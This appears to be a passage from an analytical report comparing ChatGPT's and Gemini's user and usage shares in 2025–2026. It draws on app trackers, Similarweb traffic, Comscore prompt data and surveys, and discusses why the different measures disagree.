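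Another app tracker, Apptopia, showed ChatGPT's share of the app market falling below half even earlier, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*).

### Visits to websites

Similarweb estimates website traffic. Its *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits to AI websites falling from about 76% to about 53% in a year, while Gemini's rises to more than a quarter. A PPC Land (2026) article on Similarweb's spring data reports Gemini's share rising from 8.9% to 27.3%.

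These are shares of visits, so a person who visits ten times counts ten times. They also leave out mobile apps. Epoch AI found that visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025 while its weekly users roughly tripled, probably because many people were using the app instead. If ChatGPT's users have moved to the app faster than Gemini's, ChatGPT would have lost web share even without losing users to Gemini.

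A site's visits can grow even as its share falls. According to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026), AI websites received 9.5 billion visits a month in the year to May 2026, up 70%. If that growth covers the same period as Similarweb's shares, ChatGPT's visits rose by almost a fifth, while Gemini's grew about fivefold.

Other trackers report a smaller share for Gemini. The research company Datos put it at 16% of US visits to AI tools in March 2026, up from 10% in November, according to PPC Land. The figures could differ because the trackers cover different countries, count different tools or use different methods.

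### Comscore's prompt shares

Comscore measures prompts to seven assistants in the United States.

| Assistant | Share of prompts, January 2026 | Share of prompts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 2% | 11% |

According to *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026), the data come from 500,000 to a million people who agreed to let Comscore track them. The panel is large, but people who volunteer for tracking may not be typical. Rijo noted that Comscore did not disclose panel sizes or margins of error for the prompt shares, so Guaglione's range may describe the report as a whole.

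The shares also measure prompts rather than people, so they could change a lot if a small group of programmers moved their work from ChatGPT to another assistant while almost everyone else carried on as before. They don't show whether people sent ChatGPT fewer prompts, either. Total prompts across all assistants had to grow by 40% between January and June for the number sent to ChatGPT to stay level. Comscore told Guaglione that overall use was growing, but didn't say by how much.

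Comscore also counts conversations. According to Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, Americans had 168 million conversations with ChatGPT on desktop computers in June. They had 89 million with Gemini, up from 8 million a year earlier. Gemini's growth slowed in early summer.

ChatGPT's lead in desktop visitors was larger, at least in March 2026, when Comscore (2026) counted 33.9 million in the United States for ChatGPT and 10.7 million for Gemini. Conversations were about equally long that month, averaging 4.9 prompts on ChatGPT and 4.6 on Gemini, according to Comscore's *Q1 2026 AI Intelligence Report* (2026).

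### What people say they use

Surveys can cover phones, computers and every kind of app at once, and they count people instead of visits or prompts. But they depend on what respondents remember and on whether they know which product they used.

Epoch AI found 35% weekly use for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini in an online poll of 5,660 American adults, weighted to represent registered voters, from 25 November to 3 December 2025 (*Polling on AI usage*, 2025). For its March 2026 poll, Epoch AI worked with Ipsos, which recruits its panel by sampling postal addresses. This better represents all adults, including those who would never sign up for an online survey.

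Edison Research surveys a similar panel twice a month (*Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months*, 2026), and PPC Land (2026) reported Edison's results for each chatbot. Pew Research Center, the fourth source in the table, asked people whether they ever use each chatbot (*Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 2026).

| Survey date | Question | ChatGPT | Gemini | Source |
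|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | Past week | 35% | 24% | Epoch AI |
| February 2026 | Past week | 36% | 25% | PPC Land |
| February 2026 | Ever use | 44% | 24% | Pew Research Center |
| March 2026 | Past week | 31% | 21% | Ipsos |
| May 2026 | Past week | 43% | 38% | PPC Land |

In each of the three weekly results up to March, ChatGPT had between 1.4 and 1.5 times as many users as Gemini.

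Edison's May result is very different, with Gemini up 13 points in three months. Epoch AI ran three polls with Ipsos in March and April, and Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise. Gemini could have made most of its gain after those polls, but that would be extremely fast. Edison's respondents may also have started counting other things as Gemini, such as AI summaries in Search. It would be safer to wait for another survey before concluding that Gemini has nearly caught up in the United States.

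Epoch AI's polls will be harder to use for this because the October edition of *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began a new monthly series with slightly different questions. For example, it asked about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week". Small changes in wording can affect answers, so a difference between March and October may not be a real change in use.

### What people mean by "Gemini"

In March, Ipsos also asked people who said they had used Gemini how they had reached it, allowing more than one answer. Only 39% had typed a question in the Gemini app or on its website, while 47% had seen an AI-written summary above ordinary search results and 32% had used Gemini inside another Google product such as Gmail.

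Epoch AI added the question for companies that build AI into services people already use (*Polling on AI usage*, March 2026 edition). Like Google, Microsoft does this, and 61% of Copilot users had used Copilot inside another Microsoft product.

If 39% of the 21% of American adults who reported using Gemini had typed into its app or website, that would be about 8% of all American adults, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The estimate is rough because only 264 people answered the follow-up question. It may also be too low for the Gemini app because it leaves out people who only speak to Gemini on a phone.

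Surveys can miss people as well. Someone who says "Hey Google" to set a timer may not know that Gemini answered. In December 2025 PPC Land reported that Google was automatically sending Google Assistant requests to Gemini on devices with both installed.

### Why a preinstalled assistant is hard to track

Outside trackers also have trouble counting the users of a preinstalled app. Download counts may miss people who never had to download Gemini, while installation counts will include phones whose owners never open it.

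An app can have far more installations than monthly users. *Google Gemini* (2026), from the small app tracker AppGoblin, lists 2.1 billion installations on Android but only about 257 million monthly users. By July of that year, Google had reported 950 million monthly users across all devices. Many of them could be on the web or on iPhones, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference between the two user counts.

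AppGoblin's iPhone estimate looks worse. AppGoblin's *Google Gemini* lists 9.7 million monthly users for the iPhone app, about a tenth of Google's iOS figure. Preinstallation can't explain that gap, because Gemini doesn't come installed on iPhones. AppGoblin's model may be poor, so its Android figure isn't good evidence that Google exaggerates.

Better trackers may still miss people who use the Gemini overlay. If someone opens it by holding down the power button while reading a news site, a tracker that records the app on the screen might register only the browser, and a web tracker would record no visit to the Gemini website. This affects ChatGPT less because people mostly use its app or website. Trackers may therefore underestimate Gemini's users relative to ChatGPT's, while surveys may overestimate them by including people who only saw a summary in Search.

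### Which comparisons hold across sources?

ChatGPT leads in all of these sources, but its number ranges from 1.1 to almost four times Gemini's. All the figures below are from 2026.

| What the source measures | Where and when | ChatGPT ÷ Gemini | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users, any kind of Gemini | US, May | 1.1 | PPC Land |
| Weekly users, any kind of Gemini | US, March | 1.5 | Ipsos |
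| Prompts | US, June | 1.7 | Guaglione |
| Desktop conversations | US, June | 1.9 | Keys |
| Website visits | Worldwide, spring | 1.9 | PPC Land |
| Desktop visitors | US, March | 3.2 | Comscore |
| Weekly users, Gemini only if typed in its app or website | US, March | About 3.8 | Ipsos |

Some of the variation comes from timing, because Gemini grew quickly between March and June. But the three results for March alone range from 1.5 to 3.8. ChatGPT's lead was smallest when Gemini users included people who came across it in Search or Gmail, and much larger among desktop visitors and people who typed into the app or website. These figures cover only the United States, so they don't show ChatGPT's lead worldwide. The best available worldwide estimate is still the one converted from ChatGPT's weekly count, which gives it 1.4 to 1.8 billion monthly users compared with Gemini's billion.

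The trackers also agree that ChatGPT's share has fallen since 2025. Similarweb and Comscore show Gemini gaining much of what ChatGPT lost, yet Google's and OpenAI's own user counts have grown at about the same rate over the past year. Both can be true because most of the trackers' figures measure visits or prompts instead of people. Google's figures show requests to Gemini growing much faster than its monthly users, which would raise Gemini's share of usage even if its share of users stayed the same.
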